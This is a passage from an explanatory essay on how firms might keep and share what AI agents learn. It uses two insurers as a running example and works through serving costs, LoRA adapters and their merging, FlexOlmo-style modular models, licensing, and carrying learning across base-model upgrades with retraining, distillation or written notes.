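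DeepSeek reports that each expert in its own service usually processes at most 256 tokens at a time and that fetching weights is still the bottleneck, which is consistent with this calculation because 256 is below 300. Since each token goes to one expert in 32, 256 tokens per expert corresponds to a batch of up to about 8,000. The formula also leaves out the memory each request needs for its own context, which raises the best batch size.

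### What a lone user pays

Patel also wrote that someone running a model alone might be over 100 times less efficient. One might expect the penalty to be 5,400, the same as the batch size, but a single token needs only its own experts. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* make the same point about another model, GLM-5: with one request, the GPU fetches just the active weights. The comparison is then

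(N_active / M) ÷ (N_active / C) = C / M ≈ 300

So the theoretical penalty is about 300, and Patel's figure is reasonable.

Measurements lead to a similar answer. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-V3 on eight H200 GPUs with different numbers of requests. Three other reports show how larger shared deployments of DeepSeek's models perform on similar chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the speed of DeepSeek's own service. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system with 96 GPUs, and the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, published their own result.

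| Deployment | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|
| 2 requests at once (Yang and colleagues) | 10 |
| 128 requests at once (Yang and colleagues) | 172 |
| DeepSeek's own service | 1,850 |
| Large shared deployment (vLLM) | 2,200 |
| 96 GPUs (LMSYS) | 2,800 |

The first two rows use half of the published totals because those totals appear to include the tokens the model read as well as those it wrote. Sharing increases output per GPU roughly 200-fold or more compared with serving only two requests. The true gap is somewhat smaller because DeepSeek and LMSYS use separate GPUs to read the requests and don't count those GPUs in these figures.

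Software written for a single user also narrows the gap. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports that one server generated 271 tokens a second for one request to a newer DeepSeek model. If the server had the usual eight GPUs, that is 34 tokens a second per GPU, between a fiftieth and an eightieth of what the large services reached with the older model. A hundredfold gap is a fair round estimate.

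### A fork for one insurer

A private fork has its own weights, so the provider can't batch its requests with anyone else's. Suppose the larger insurer's agent settles 10,000 claims a year and writes 20,000 tokens on each. Over 2,000 working hours, that is about 28 tokens a second. In Yang and colleagues' test with two requests, each request produced about 41 tokens a second. At that speed, the agent would be working on less than one claim at a time, on average.

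| Arrangement | GPU hours a year | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fork of DeepSeek-V3: eight GPUs during working hours | 16,000 | $32,000 |
| The same fork, with each day's claims run together | about 740 | about $1,500 |
| Fork of a small model: one GPU during working hours | 2,000 | $4,000 |
| Shared base model, at 2,000 tokens a second per GPU | 28 | $56 |

These figures cover only the computing needed to generate the answers. In the earlier lock-in example, the agent's learning was worth $30,000 a year to an insurer, which is less than the first fork would cost.

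The second row shows that a fork can be workable for tasks that can wait. If the insurer collected its 40 daily claims and ran them together in the evening, they would share the weights. At Yang and colleagues' speed for 32 requests, this would take eight GPUs about 22 minutes a day, plus the time to load the model. But an agent that answers policyholders on the phone can't wait until evening.

Forks could also be worth the cost for companies with more to gain. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that firms spend over $200,000 a year on one senior engineer, and suggests they might pay for a constantly updated model that knows all their code and internal discussions. A large bank with thousands of agents running at once could fill its own batches. Patel concludes that personalized weights favor big organizations, unless a company's knowledge fits in a low-rank adapter.

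### Many adapters on one model

An adapter lets the insurer's requests share a batch with other customers' requests. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The GPU fetches the base matrix W once and applies it to every request in the batch. It then applies each customer's own A and B, which contain far fewer numbers than W, to that customer's requests and adds the results to W's output.

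This works only if the provider keeps the adapter separate. The provider could instead add BA to W permanently, which saves a little arithmetic but produces a full set of weights that only one customer can use. *EdgeLoRA* (2025) points out that requests for the same adapter seldom arrive together, so a provider has to be able to handle requests for different adapters together.

Adapters also save memory, although the amount depends on the model. Chen and colleagues give these sizes at rank 64:

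| Base model | Size of the model | Size of one adapter | Adapters per 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 474 |
| Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 59 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 16 |

One hundred insurers with forks of the 70B model would need 14,000 GB. With adapters they would need 245 GB, including the base model.

Qwen's adapters are much larger because the model has 128 experts in each layer, and each expert gets its own pair of matrices. An adapter takes up about a tenth as much memory as the model. Most of the largest new models are mixtures of experts, so this is a growing problem. Thinking Machines kept adapters smaller by dividing the rank by the number of experts each token uses. Qwen uses eight per token, so this would cut its adapter from 6.18 GB to roughly 0.8 GB, though the adapter would also have less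 capacity.

If the adapters don't all fit in the GPUs' memory, some requests have to wait. Chen and colleagues tested 256 adapters for Mixtral on eight GPUs, with a few adapters receiving most of the requests. They wanted 95% of answers to begin within a quarter of a second, but when only a small share of the adapters fit in memory, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds. Waits fell sharply as more adapters fit.

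One solution is to keep the adapters on a separate group of GPUs that serves several copies of the base model. A system built this way handled up to about three times as many requests within the time limits as earlier systems, and the share of adapters that reliably met those limits rose by 54%.

Adapters of different ranks can also slow one another down when they share a machine. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a system that plans for this. At best, it processed twice as much as other ways of serving adapters and needed half as many GPUs. The comparisons did not include forks. Businesses' cloud services already run thousands of specialized models as adapters on shared base models, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026).

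The same survey warns that letting customers with similar requests reuse one another's stored calculations, another way to save memory, creates serious privacy and security risks. The two insurers can safely share the base model's weights, which contain nothing about either of them, but the provider should keep the calculations from each insurer's claims separate.

Small customers may still get slower service. If the smaller insurer sends only a few requests an hour, its adapter will often not be in the GPU's memory when a request arrives, and the agent will pause while the adapter loads. That delay is a much smaller problem than paying for eight GPUs that sit mostly idle. The smaller insurer could therefore afford an agent trained on its own 2,000 claims, running in the same batch as its rival's. Its agent would still refuse to pay for the ruined ceiling, because the correction is in the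 other insurer's adapter.

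## Combining modules from different owners

The quickest way to correct the smaller insurer's agent would be to lend it the larger insurer's adapter. But the smaller insurer has an adapter of its own, and its agent would need both. The simplest way to combine them is to add both corrections to the base model's weights, as in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026):

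W′ = W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂

B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ are the two adapters' corrections, and each λ (lambda) sets the strength of one correction. Setting both to 1 adds the corrections in full, and setting both to ½ averages them. Neither insurer has to show the other any claims. If this worked for 100 insurers, they could get much of the benefit of a pool without creating one.

### Why separately trained adapters interfere

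Suppose the base model underestimates the repair bill for a ruined ceiling by $1,000, whatever the building's age. The larger insurer's ceiling claims all come from old buildings. Its adapter learns to add $1,000 to them, but the claims don't show whether the ceiling or the old building explains the extra cost, so training adds $500 for the ceiling and $500 for the old building. The smaller insurer's ceiling claims all come from new buildings, so its adapter adds the full $1,000 for the ceiling.

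| Claim | Correction needed | Adapters added | Adapters averaged | One adapter trained on both firms' claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined ceiling, old building | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ruined ceiling, new building | $1,000 | $1,500 | $750 | $1,000 |
| Other damage, old building | $0 | $500 | $250 | $0 |

Each adapter gives correct estimates for its own insurer's ceiling claims. Adding them corrects the same mistake twice, and averaging them leaves estimates for new buildings $250 too low. Training on both insurers' claims gets every case right, because together the claims show that the building's age makes no difference. Using only the smaller insurer's adapter would work too, but nobody could know that without claims from both firms.

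Real adapters change many more weights and can overlap in many more ways. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) suggests that low-rank adapters are harder to merge than fully trained models because each adapter can change the weights in only a few patterns, and different tasks tend to use the same ones.

Merged adapters can also fail to connect related facts. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where people live, then combined the two and asked where a person's spouse lives. The models got fewer than 10% of these questions right, even when prompted to reason step by step. They also proved, for a much simplified model, that adding two such adapters produces a mixture of two answers instead of following the chain from one fact to the next. A third adapter trained on the combined answers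 helped, but only someone with both sets of facts could make it. In insurance, one firm's adapter might have learned that a plumbing company forges invoices, and another's that the company has changed its name. An agent with both adapters could still accept a forged invoice issued under the new name.

### What happens as firms add more adapters

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four sound public adapters to a Llama model with eight billion weights. The model's score on school math problems fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and its programming score fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. Halving each adapter's strength restored the math score and raised the programming score to 56.1%. But none of the four adapters had improved the math score on its own, so halving their strength mainly limited the damage.

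The loss can grow with each added adapter, even when all of them are relevant. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) describes a test in which each adapter held the contents of one scientific paper. For each question, the researchers merged exactly the adapters needed to answer it. Performance was best with one adapter and fell steadily as the number rose to five.

Adapters merge better when they are trained for it. In *HiP-LoRA* (2026), ordinary adapters lost 13.8 points on average after merging, and 38% of merges counted as failures. Limiting how far each adapter could change the most important patterns in the base model's weights cut the average loss to 4.7 points and the failure rate to 4.5%. Insurers that agreed on such a method in advance could therefore combine their adapters with much less risk of a failed merge, without seeing one another's claims.

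One large study seems to contradict these results. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from specialists in nine subjects, such as algebra, chemistry and programming. On average, the prediction error L kept falling as the number of specialists k increased:

L(k) = L∞ + A/(k + b)

L∞ is the error that remains however many specialists are merged, A sets the size of the possible improvement, and b is a small adjustment. If b is zero, going from one specialist to five delivers 80% of the improvement available from merging more specialists. The researchers averaged over many different choices of specialists, and a larger group is more likely to include one that suits the test. They also trained all nine specialists with the same settings. Their result shows that merging can produce a better generalist, but a lesson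 that only one firm has learned may still be diluted, because each of 100 equally weighted modules contributes 1% of the combined correction.

*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an open market in modules. The researchers collected 958 adapters that users had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face and tried to use them to improve a model's performance on 62 tasks, with 100 examples of each. Combining adapters beat the base model but added little to what a new adapter could learn from the same 100 examples. Adapters filled with random numbers did about as well as the real ones. Knowledge did transfer when the researchers made highly relevant adapters themselves, so a group of insurers combining their adapters might get better results than the study got with adapters from unrelated users.

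Another option is to choose adapters for each request. In the ceiling example, using the larger insurer's adapter for old buildings and the smaller one's for new buildings gets every ceiling claim right. For each input, *LoRA on the Go* (2025) gives relevant adapters more weight and unrelated ones almost none. It reports little destructive interference among the 20 adapters it selects. But the choice has to be accurate. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, picking an adapter by how similar its text was to the question could do worse than using one adapter trained on everything.

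### FlexOlmo: a router without joint training

FlexOlmo, released in July 2025, trains the modules to work with a router from the start. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, developed it at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, with several universities. It works as follows:

1. The developers train a public model and give every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the model's feed-forward blocks, the large blocks that contain most of its weights. The duplicates become the owner's expert, which it trains on private data. The original blocks and everything else stay frozen.
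3. During this training, a router chooses between the public blocks and the new expert for each token, so the expert learns to work alongside the public model.
4. The owner also creates an address for its expert, a list of numbers that starts as the average of numerical summaries of 1,000 of its documents. Training then adjusts it.
5. Owners hand over their experts and addresses but keep their data. The developers put all the addresses into one router, which sends each token to the experts whose addresses match it best.

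The router scores expert i on token x as

score = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

where rᵢ is the address and the dot measures how well it matches the token. The handicap bᵢ is negative because each expert has competed only with the public model in training, and might otherwise claim too many tokens once other experts join. The developers can also retrain the router on public documents that resemble each owner's data, which still doesn't require access to the private documents.

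Shi and colleagues had no real private data, so they set aside seven collections to play that role: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, math and Reddit posts. These ranged from 10 billion to 202 billion tokens. The public model had seven billion weights and had trained on a trillion tokens, and each expert trained on 50 billion more. The main comparison used only the math, code and educational experts:

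| System | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Average of separately trained models' weights | 39.6 |
| Best earlier method, which blends the models' predictions | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without retraining the router | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Model trained on pooled data, same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
| Model trained on all the pooled data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

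FlexOlmo achieved about 75% of the improvement from full pooling (10.9 of 14.6 points). The share was 94% in math and 63% in programming. The score dropped to 38.8 when the experts weren't trained alongside the public model.

With all seven experts, the average score over a wider set of 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4, but Shi and colleagues didn't train a pooled model for comparison. They describe the overall gain as 41%, although the averages in their two main tests rise by only 30% and 24%. In another test, they added math and code experts to a stronger public model. The expanded model scored 52.8, while a conventional model trained with the same amount of computation scored 49.8, but the expanded model needed 2.5 times as much computation to run.

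An owner can leave by having the developers delete its expert and address. This takes no training, and none of the remaining experts has learned from that owner's data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at most other tasks. This is much cleaner than machine unlearning, provided that whoever runs the model deletes the files.

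### Successors to FlexOlmo

Full-size experts quickly make the combined model too large for many organizations to run. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compressed six of FlexOlmo's experts into low-rank modules of different sizes, cutting the number of weights in the news expert by 99.96%. The whole model shrank from 33.3 billion weights to 10.8 billion, and its average score on general tests rose from 45.5 to 47.2.

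Their retests of the original FlexOlmo were less encouraging. With six experts plus the public blocks, it scored 45.5 when it used four of the seven sets of blocks per token and 41.3 when it used all seven. The public model with just the math expert scored 47.8. The other five experts might have helped on news writing or programming, which these tests didn't cover, but adding a module won't necessarily improve a firm's agent.

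Pirchert and colleagues developed FlexMoRE under Danish Foundation Models, a project to build Danish-language AI. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) explains that hospitals, universities and public bodies hold data the project needs but often can't share it. The project's goal is for users to download only the languages and subjects they need. Most of these institutions don't compete with one another, so they are better candidates for sharing than the two insurers.

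Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to post-training, the later stages in which models learn to follow instructions and use tools. Their system, BAR, gained skills as they added experts:

| Experts included | Overall | Math | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Math | 38.9 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
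| Math and code | 42.3 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| Math, code and tool use | 46.5 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| All four | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Retraining one model on all the data scored 50.5, so BAR achieved 93% of the improvement, although BAR had several times as many weights. Its conversational score fell from 48.9 to 38.7. Averaging the weights of models that had gone through the same full training scored only 6.5, so the resulting model barely worked. Replacing BAR's code expert with a better version raised its programming score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed its other scores by less than two points.

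BAR is less suitable than FlexOlmo for owners who don't trust one another. Its router has to train on a small sample of data from every subject. BAR also averages some shared layers that the owners' training has changed, so deleting an expert doesn't remove everything the model learned from that owner. Ai2's newest modular model, EMO, suits the insurers even less. According to *EMO* (2026), its experts develop specialties by themselves during joint training, and an eighth of them can handle a given task almost as well as the whole model. But those specialties follow the content of the data, so no expert corresponds to one firm.

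### Agents that consult one another

Firms could also keep their modules in-house and let their agents ask one another for help. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, argue that continual learning should focus on combining and coordinating models. They accept that developers will keep updating large models and fine-tuning them for particular tasks, but consider both too slow when rules or tools change within minutes. A system with swappable components can adapt sooner. They imagine many institutions contributing components for others to reuse, in a "circular economy of AI components."

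In this arrangement, the smaller insurer's agent might describe its ceiling claim to the larger insurer's agent, which would reply that its own company pays when the leak began upstairs. The larger insurer could charge for each answer and stop answering at any time, and the adapters couldn't interfere with each other because nobody would merge them. However, the smaller insurer would have to describe its claims to a competitor.

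Bell and colleagues present an argument without experiments and list serious open problems. A system has to divide a task sensibly and choose the right agent for each part, and one agent's mistake can spread to the others. If a claim passes through three agents that are each right 95% of the time, and none catches another's errors, the final decision will be right about 86% of the time. Bell and colleagues also cite the idea that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the best individuals. This may not apply as well to modules built on one base model, since they probably share many of its blind spots.

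### What a removable module doesn't protect

A removable module can still help a rival win customers. But removability helps limit free-riding, because the company running the modules can give each insurer access only to modules from firms that share theirs with that insurer.

Removal also can't undo what a rival has already learned. If the larger insurer hands over the file, it has to trust the smaller one to delete it. If the file stays on a provider's machines, the provider can cut off access, but by then the smaller insurer may have collected thousands of answers to learn from.

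The module may also reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 math documents and had them generate the next 256 tokens ten times. They counted a document as reproduced if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. FlexOlmo with its math expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents, and an ordinary model trained on the same data reproduced 1.6%. The public model, which had not seen the documents, reproduced 0.1%. At FlexOlmo's rate, about 70 of the larger insurer's 10,000 claims could leak. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive data, though it usually reduces accuracy.

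Separate modules can make some leaks worse. If one insurer's module reveals what share of its claims involve landlords, everyone knows which insurer the figure describes, whereas a large pool would hide that.

Buyers face risks too. Aharon and colleagues checked 80 randomly chosen public adapters to see whether each was made for the base model its owner named and whether it noticeably changed that model. Only 7.5% passed. In a controlled test, leaving out one adapter made for the wrong version of Llama reduced the damage caused by merging from 21.7 points to 9.2. These checks can't detect backdoors, and an adapter that behaves well alone may still cause problems when combined with others. For example, *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes merged adapters that caused a model to leak reasoning text. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because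 a router that can choose any four of 100 modules has about 3.9 million possible groups.

### Licenses and payment

A license fee could persuade some rivals to share. In the earlier example of insurers with 10,000 and 2,000 claims, full sharing cost the larger insurer 28% of its profit, and the smaller one gained about twice that amount. If licensed modules worked as well as shared records, a fee between 28% and about 56% of the larger insurer's original profit would leave both better off.

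The fee would have to be fixed, because a charge per policy would raise the smaller insurer's costs and therefore its prices, which could draw attention from competition authorities. Even a large fee may not be enough if the two sell nearly identical policies and the smaller one would close without the license, because the larger insurer would be giving up a near-monopoly by granting it. A narrower license would cost the larger insurer less. For example, the larger insurer could license a module for assessing flood damage and keep the one for spotting forged invoices, or license both only to insurers in other countries.

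When many firms contribute modules to one system, they need a way to divide the income. The economist Lloyd Shapley's method credits each module with the average of what it adds over every order in which the modules could join. Suppose an insurer abroad would save $10,000 a year with a module from either of two other insurers, and $12,000 with both. Each module adds $10,000 if it joins first and $2,000 if it joins second, so each owner is credited with $6,000. A more obvious method is to remove each module in turn and measure how much worse the system gets. Removing either one costs the insurer abroad only $2,000, so this method would pay each owner $2,000 and leave the other $8,000 unassigned.

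BAR's results show why the order in which experts join matters. Adding the math expert first raised the safety score from 51.3 to 69.5, although math has little to do with safety. Morrison and colleagues had mixed general training examples into every expert's data, and the code and tool-use experts also raised safety on their own. If the system paid each owner for the improvement their expert made when it joined, the first owner would get credit for a gain that any of them could have brought.

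Paying owners each time the router selects their modules would be much simpler, but it could underpay the owner of a valuable module for rare claims that is hardly ever used. An owner could also train its module's address to attract as many requests as possible. Pirchert and colleagues also found that a module's best score alone was a poor guide to its contribution in a group. Whatever the method, the choice of tests determines how much each owner earns. FlexOlmo's news expert would have earned little or nothing on general tests, but it was clearly useful on Shi and colleagues' news-writing test.

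### Which firms would share, and how quickly lessons would spread

Modules make the most difference to firms whose main objection is to handing over raw records:

| Firms | Would they share modules? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firms doing the same work in separate markets, such as hospitals in different regions | Usually | A better agent elsewhere doesn't take their customers |
| Rivals of similar size | Sometimes | Both gain, and they can exclude firms that don't contribute |
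| A market leader and a much smaller rival | Only for a large fee or with narrow modules | The leader would otherwise lose more than it gained |
| Firms that sell expertise, such as independent claims assessors | Yes, if paid | The module is another product to sell |
| Firms that fear their AI provider | Only if someone else runs the modules | A provider can study and imitate any module it runs |

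Even if every insurer took part, combining their modules wouldn't recover everything they could learn by pooling their records. FlexOlmo and BAR recovered most of the benefit of pooling when each owner covered a different subject, but 100 insurers would mostly cover the same one. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, pooling 100 insurers' records cut the avoidable error from 10% to 1%. If a router picks one of 100 equally good modules, the error stays at 10%. Combining several modules' answers could cancel some random mistakes, but not those that all the modules make because each has seen too few examples.

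Whether pooled modules help with rare cases depends on the router. If one of ten insurers had handled a claim for a leak from upstairs, its module could help the other nine if the router found it. But FlexOlmo's addresses start as averages of each owner's documents, so insurers with similar files would have similar addresses, and the router might be unable to tell which of them had handled such a leak. A separate module for unusual claims, with its own address, would probably be easier to find.

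A lesson would also spread more slowly than in the fastest pools, where a shared model like Cursor's can pass on a correction within hours. Under the larger insurer's monthly schedule, the ceiling correction would wait about two weeks on average for the next round of training, then go through a one-week trial. If the smaller insurer then ran its own one-week trial, its agent would start using the lesson about a month after the handler made the correction. That might still be sooner than waiting for a provider to train its next major model on pooled data. A written note could reach the smaller insurer the same afternoon, once the larger one had agreed to send it.

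## Keeping what was learned when the base model changes

Providers release new base models several times a year, and an adapter works only with the model it was built for. Satya Nadella judges a firm's independence by whether it can swap the "generalist" model and keep the "company veteran" expertise. In *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem, Not Just the Model*, Waters (2026) writes that a company that loses its AI capability when it changes models "has rented intelligence." If the larger insurer keeps everything it has learned in an adapter, including the correction about the ruined ceiling, it fails Nadella's test because it can't carry that learning over to a new model.

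### Why an adapter doesn't fit another model

An adapter is a correction to one set of weights. Its matrix A needs one column for each number in the list that represents a token. If A has 4,096 columns and the new model uses lists of 5,120 numbers, the multiplication is impossible. Adding columns of zeros would make it possible, but the result would be meaningless because the numbers stand for different things in the two models.

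Suppose each list has only three numbers. In the old model, the second input number is large when the water came from another property, and the third output number pushes the agent toward paying. A rank-1 adapter connects the two if A is the row (0, 1, 0) and B is a column containing 0, 0 and 1. For the ceiling claim, the input list might be (0.2, 0.9, 0.1). A picks out the 0.9 and B adds it to the third output number, which makes the agent more likely to pay.

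The new model may also represent where the water came from, but in its first number, because its training went differently. Its second number might rise with how many photographs are in the file. The adapter would load without an error but respond to photographs. Real models spread each piece of information over many numbers, but the same mismatch occurs.

Upgrades often change a model's structure as well. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies adapters that learn one person's habits on a phone. In one of its upgrades, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, the number of layers falls from 28 to 24. All the old model's layers use ordinary attention, but only six of the new model's do, so many of the matrices that the old adapter corrected no longer exist. The vocabulary also grows from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, and the tokens are numbered differently.

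An old adapter can work less well even when the new base model has the same structure. Chen and colleagues took adapters that had learned how 19 people tagged films and copied them to a version of Qwen3-4B that differed only in its further training. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and the model mistagged 23% of the films it had previously tagged correctly. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports the same problem with Llama-3.1-8B, where every updated version did worse with the old adapter than the original model had. The size of the loss depended on the kind of update.

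### What the insurer can carry over

| What the insurer keeps | Can a new model use it? | What it loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter file | Seldom | Some of its accuracy after a small update, usually everything after a large one | Nothing to store, but a replacement |
| Settled claims with corrections and outcomes | Yes, after training | Lessons from records it has deleted | Training, testing and protecting sensitive files |
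| Private tests and practice tasks | Yes | The old agent's own habits | Staff time to keep the answers current |
| The old agent's answers to sample claims | Yes, after training | Anything the samples don't bring out | Running the old model before it disappears |
| Written notes and instructions | Yes, at once | Skill that nobody can put into words | Extra text for the agent to read on each claim |

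Retraining is the most dependable of these options. In the film-tagging test, new Qwen models retrained on each person's history were 2.4 and 2.3 points more accurate than the old personalized ones. Without any personal training, the new models were 15.4 and 12.1 points less accurate than the old personalized ones, even with a general adapter for tagging films. A better general model can therefore perform worse for a particular firm until the firm retrains it.

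By the earlier estimate, one pass through an insurer's 10,000 claims costs only about $40 in computing. If one pass were enough for each new model, retraining for four models a year would cost less than $200. Keeping the records is the larger burden. The insurer needs claim files with the handlers' decisions attached, but data protection law may require it to delete some of them. The next agent can't learn from a deleted file. The policyholder is entitled to that, but the deletion may also remove a rare case from the training data.

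Practice tasks are also cheap to run. If the new model attempts each of 1,000 claims 16 times, at 20,000 tokens per attempt, it writes 320 million tokens. At the speed of a large shared service, that would take about 44 GPU hours and cost roughly $90, not including the cost of training. The insurer can reuse the tasks with any model, as long as the scoring reflects its current policies.

The private test determines whether the new agent is good enough to take over, but an average score can hide new mistakes. If the old agent decides 320 of 400 test claims correctly and the new one decides 328 correctly, the new agent may have fixed 40 old mistakes and made 32 new ones. Those 32 could include the cases that the handlers had spent time teaching. Chen and colleagues measure these new mistakes separately, as "negative flips," and an insurer should do the same before it switches.

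### Transferring an adapter between models

Some researchers try to convert the adapter itself by finding corresponding parts of the two models and translating the correction from one to the other. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) does this between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without any training data, and reports good results. But these methods have fewer corresponding parts to match when the new model lacks the layers that the adapter changed. Chen and colleagues tried another published conversion method on an upgrade between two of Microsoft's Phi models, and it performed poorly.

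Their own system, Heirloom, transfers the old model's behavior and ignores its weights. At the insurer, the same method would go like this:

1. The insurer collects old claims and leaves out the handlers' decisions.
2. The old agent, with its adapter attached, gives a probability for each possible decision on each claim.
3. The new model reads the same claims with a new adapter and gives its own probabilities.
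4. Training adjusts the new adapter until the two sets of probabilities are close.

This is distillation. The training program measures the mismatch as

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the old agent's probability for a decision, q is the new one's, and Σ means adding up over all the decisions. Suppose the old agent gives 70% to paying the ceiling claim, 25% to refusing and 5% to asking for another report, while the new one gives 40%, 50% and 10%. Then D is about 0.18, and it falls to zero when the two agree. Matching the probabilities preserves more than matching the final decision would, because the new agent also learns which claims the old one found doubtful. The models' different vocabularies don't matter, since the comparison uses only the list of decisions. For letters and other free text, the new model trains on what the old one wrote.

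With film descriptions but no tags, Heirloom kept the accuracy that users had before the upgrade and averaged within 1.7 points of retraining on the full history. When Chen and colleagues used a teacher without the personal adapter on the same films, the results were worse, so the benefit came from what the old model had learned about each person. One upgrade took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery.

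The method was less successful elsewhere. When the phone had kept no films, Chen and colleagues used public or artificially generated descriptions, which recovered much, but usually not all, of the accuracy. Limiting storage to 128 examples also reduced accuracy in predicting how 100 users would rate products. Retraining still worked better for writing headlines in a user's style. The models were small, and the tasks were simple compared with settling a claim, which takes many steps.

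Insurers usually have to keep records of their decisions, so most would do better to retrain on those. Distillation is useful for decisions they have had to delete, but the old agent's answers may reproduce what the insurer was supposed to erase, which raises a legal question. Distillation also copies the old agent's mistakes, and it requires the old agent to be running or to have answered the sample claims before the provider withdrew it. Providers of closed models also usually ban training other models on their outputs.

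### Can written notes replace training?

Notes pass Nadella's test most easily. On its first day, the new agent can read the rule about slow leaks from someone else's flat, and the insurer doesn't need to train anything. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* argues that notes will never be enough for whole jobs. Patel imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what she learned and hands the notes to the next beginner, who does the same. He thinks that no matter how many students do this, none will play well on the first try, because at some point the experience has to get into the brain.

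*Prosaic Continual Learning* takes the opposite side. Its author expects longer contexts and better note-taking to replace weight updates for most practical purposes. In this scheme, an agent that finishes a task writes a few short memories that it will always see, such as the language a company prefers, and detailed documentation that it can search when needed. A new model inherits both and starts by tidying them up. The author thinks notes have worked badly so far mainly because writing them is hard. A model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and guess how that copy will interpret a short description of it. Developers could train for this by scoring a model on how well later copies perform with its notes. The author had not tested the idea.

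The essay also estimates how long the space for memories would last. An agent with 500,000 tokens to spare would run out after 50 days if it did ten tasks a day and stored 1,000 tokens of memories per task. The author chose these numbers to be close to a worst case. If the larger insurer's handlers overrule the agent on 60 claims a month, and each correction becomes a 100-token rule, the same space would last about seven years.

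The insurer would run into the cost sooner than the limit. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that when a system only adds notes and loads them all, the text it reads for each request grows in proportion to the number of lessons. If it retrieves a fixed amount, the text stays the same length. After a year the insurer would have 72,000 tokens of rules. Loading all of them for each of 10,000 claims would use 720 million tokens and cost $3,600 at an illustrative $5 per million. Loading only the 2,000 most relevant tokens for each claim would cost $100, but the agent would sometimes miss the rule it needed.

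The saxophone comparison is strongest for skills that even an expert can't explain. A claims handler may sense that an invoice is forged without knowing why, and a note saying "look carefully" won't help. The comparison is weaker for the ceiling claim, where one sentence contains the whole lesson. Notes can also hold examples. An agent can keep ten forged invoices and compare the next one with them, while a student can't learn much from a recording of someone else's fingers. A model also starts with far more relevant skill than someone who has never touched a saxophone. The gains from note-taking in the board-game tests of late 2026 fit the second view better than Patel's.

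Direct comparisons don't settle how much of the gain a firm would keep after changing models. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' test, keeping past attempts in context accounted for about nine-tenths of the best improvement, so a firm might keep most of the gain even if it had also trained an adapter and lost it in the change. But the agent was rereading its own attempts, and a different model may learn less from them. The attempts were also complete records of the work, so the test is weak evidence about short written rules.

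Earlier studies that Mirtaheri and colleagues cite also disagree. Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that improving a model's instructions could beat reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) on the same data. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that models could apply what they learned from context more flexibly than what they learned from further training. Fallah and colleagues (2026), however, found that weight updates did better when an agent had to keep following instructions in a test designed to make it fail. Which method works better seems to depend on the task, and the tasks tested so far are much shorter than a year's work in a claims department.

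A firm can also make training data from its notes. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent that turns its recent experience into questions and answers while it works, then trains a small set of extra weights on them. Frequent updates may compress the evidence too much, while waiting longer leaves the agent with more text to read and makes the lessons harder to pick out. An insurer that saved the questions and answers could also train its next model on them. A firm could similarly use a hypernetwork to generate adapters from its documents, although someone would have to train a new hypernetwork for each base model.

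Even notes don't transfer perfectly between models. In an example from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a stored note about an apple when it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored the note. A rule that one model applies sensibly could lead another to pay for every leak. The insurer would still need to run its private test, but it could fix the problem by rewording the rule.

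### When the replacement isn't the customer's choice

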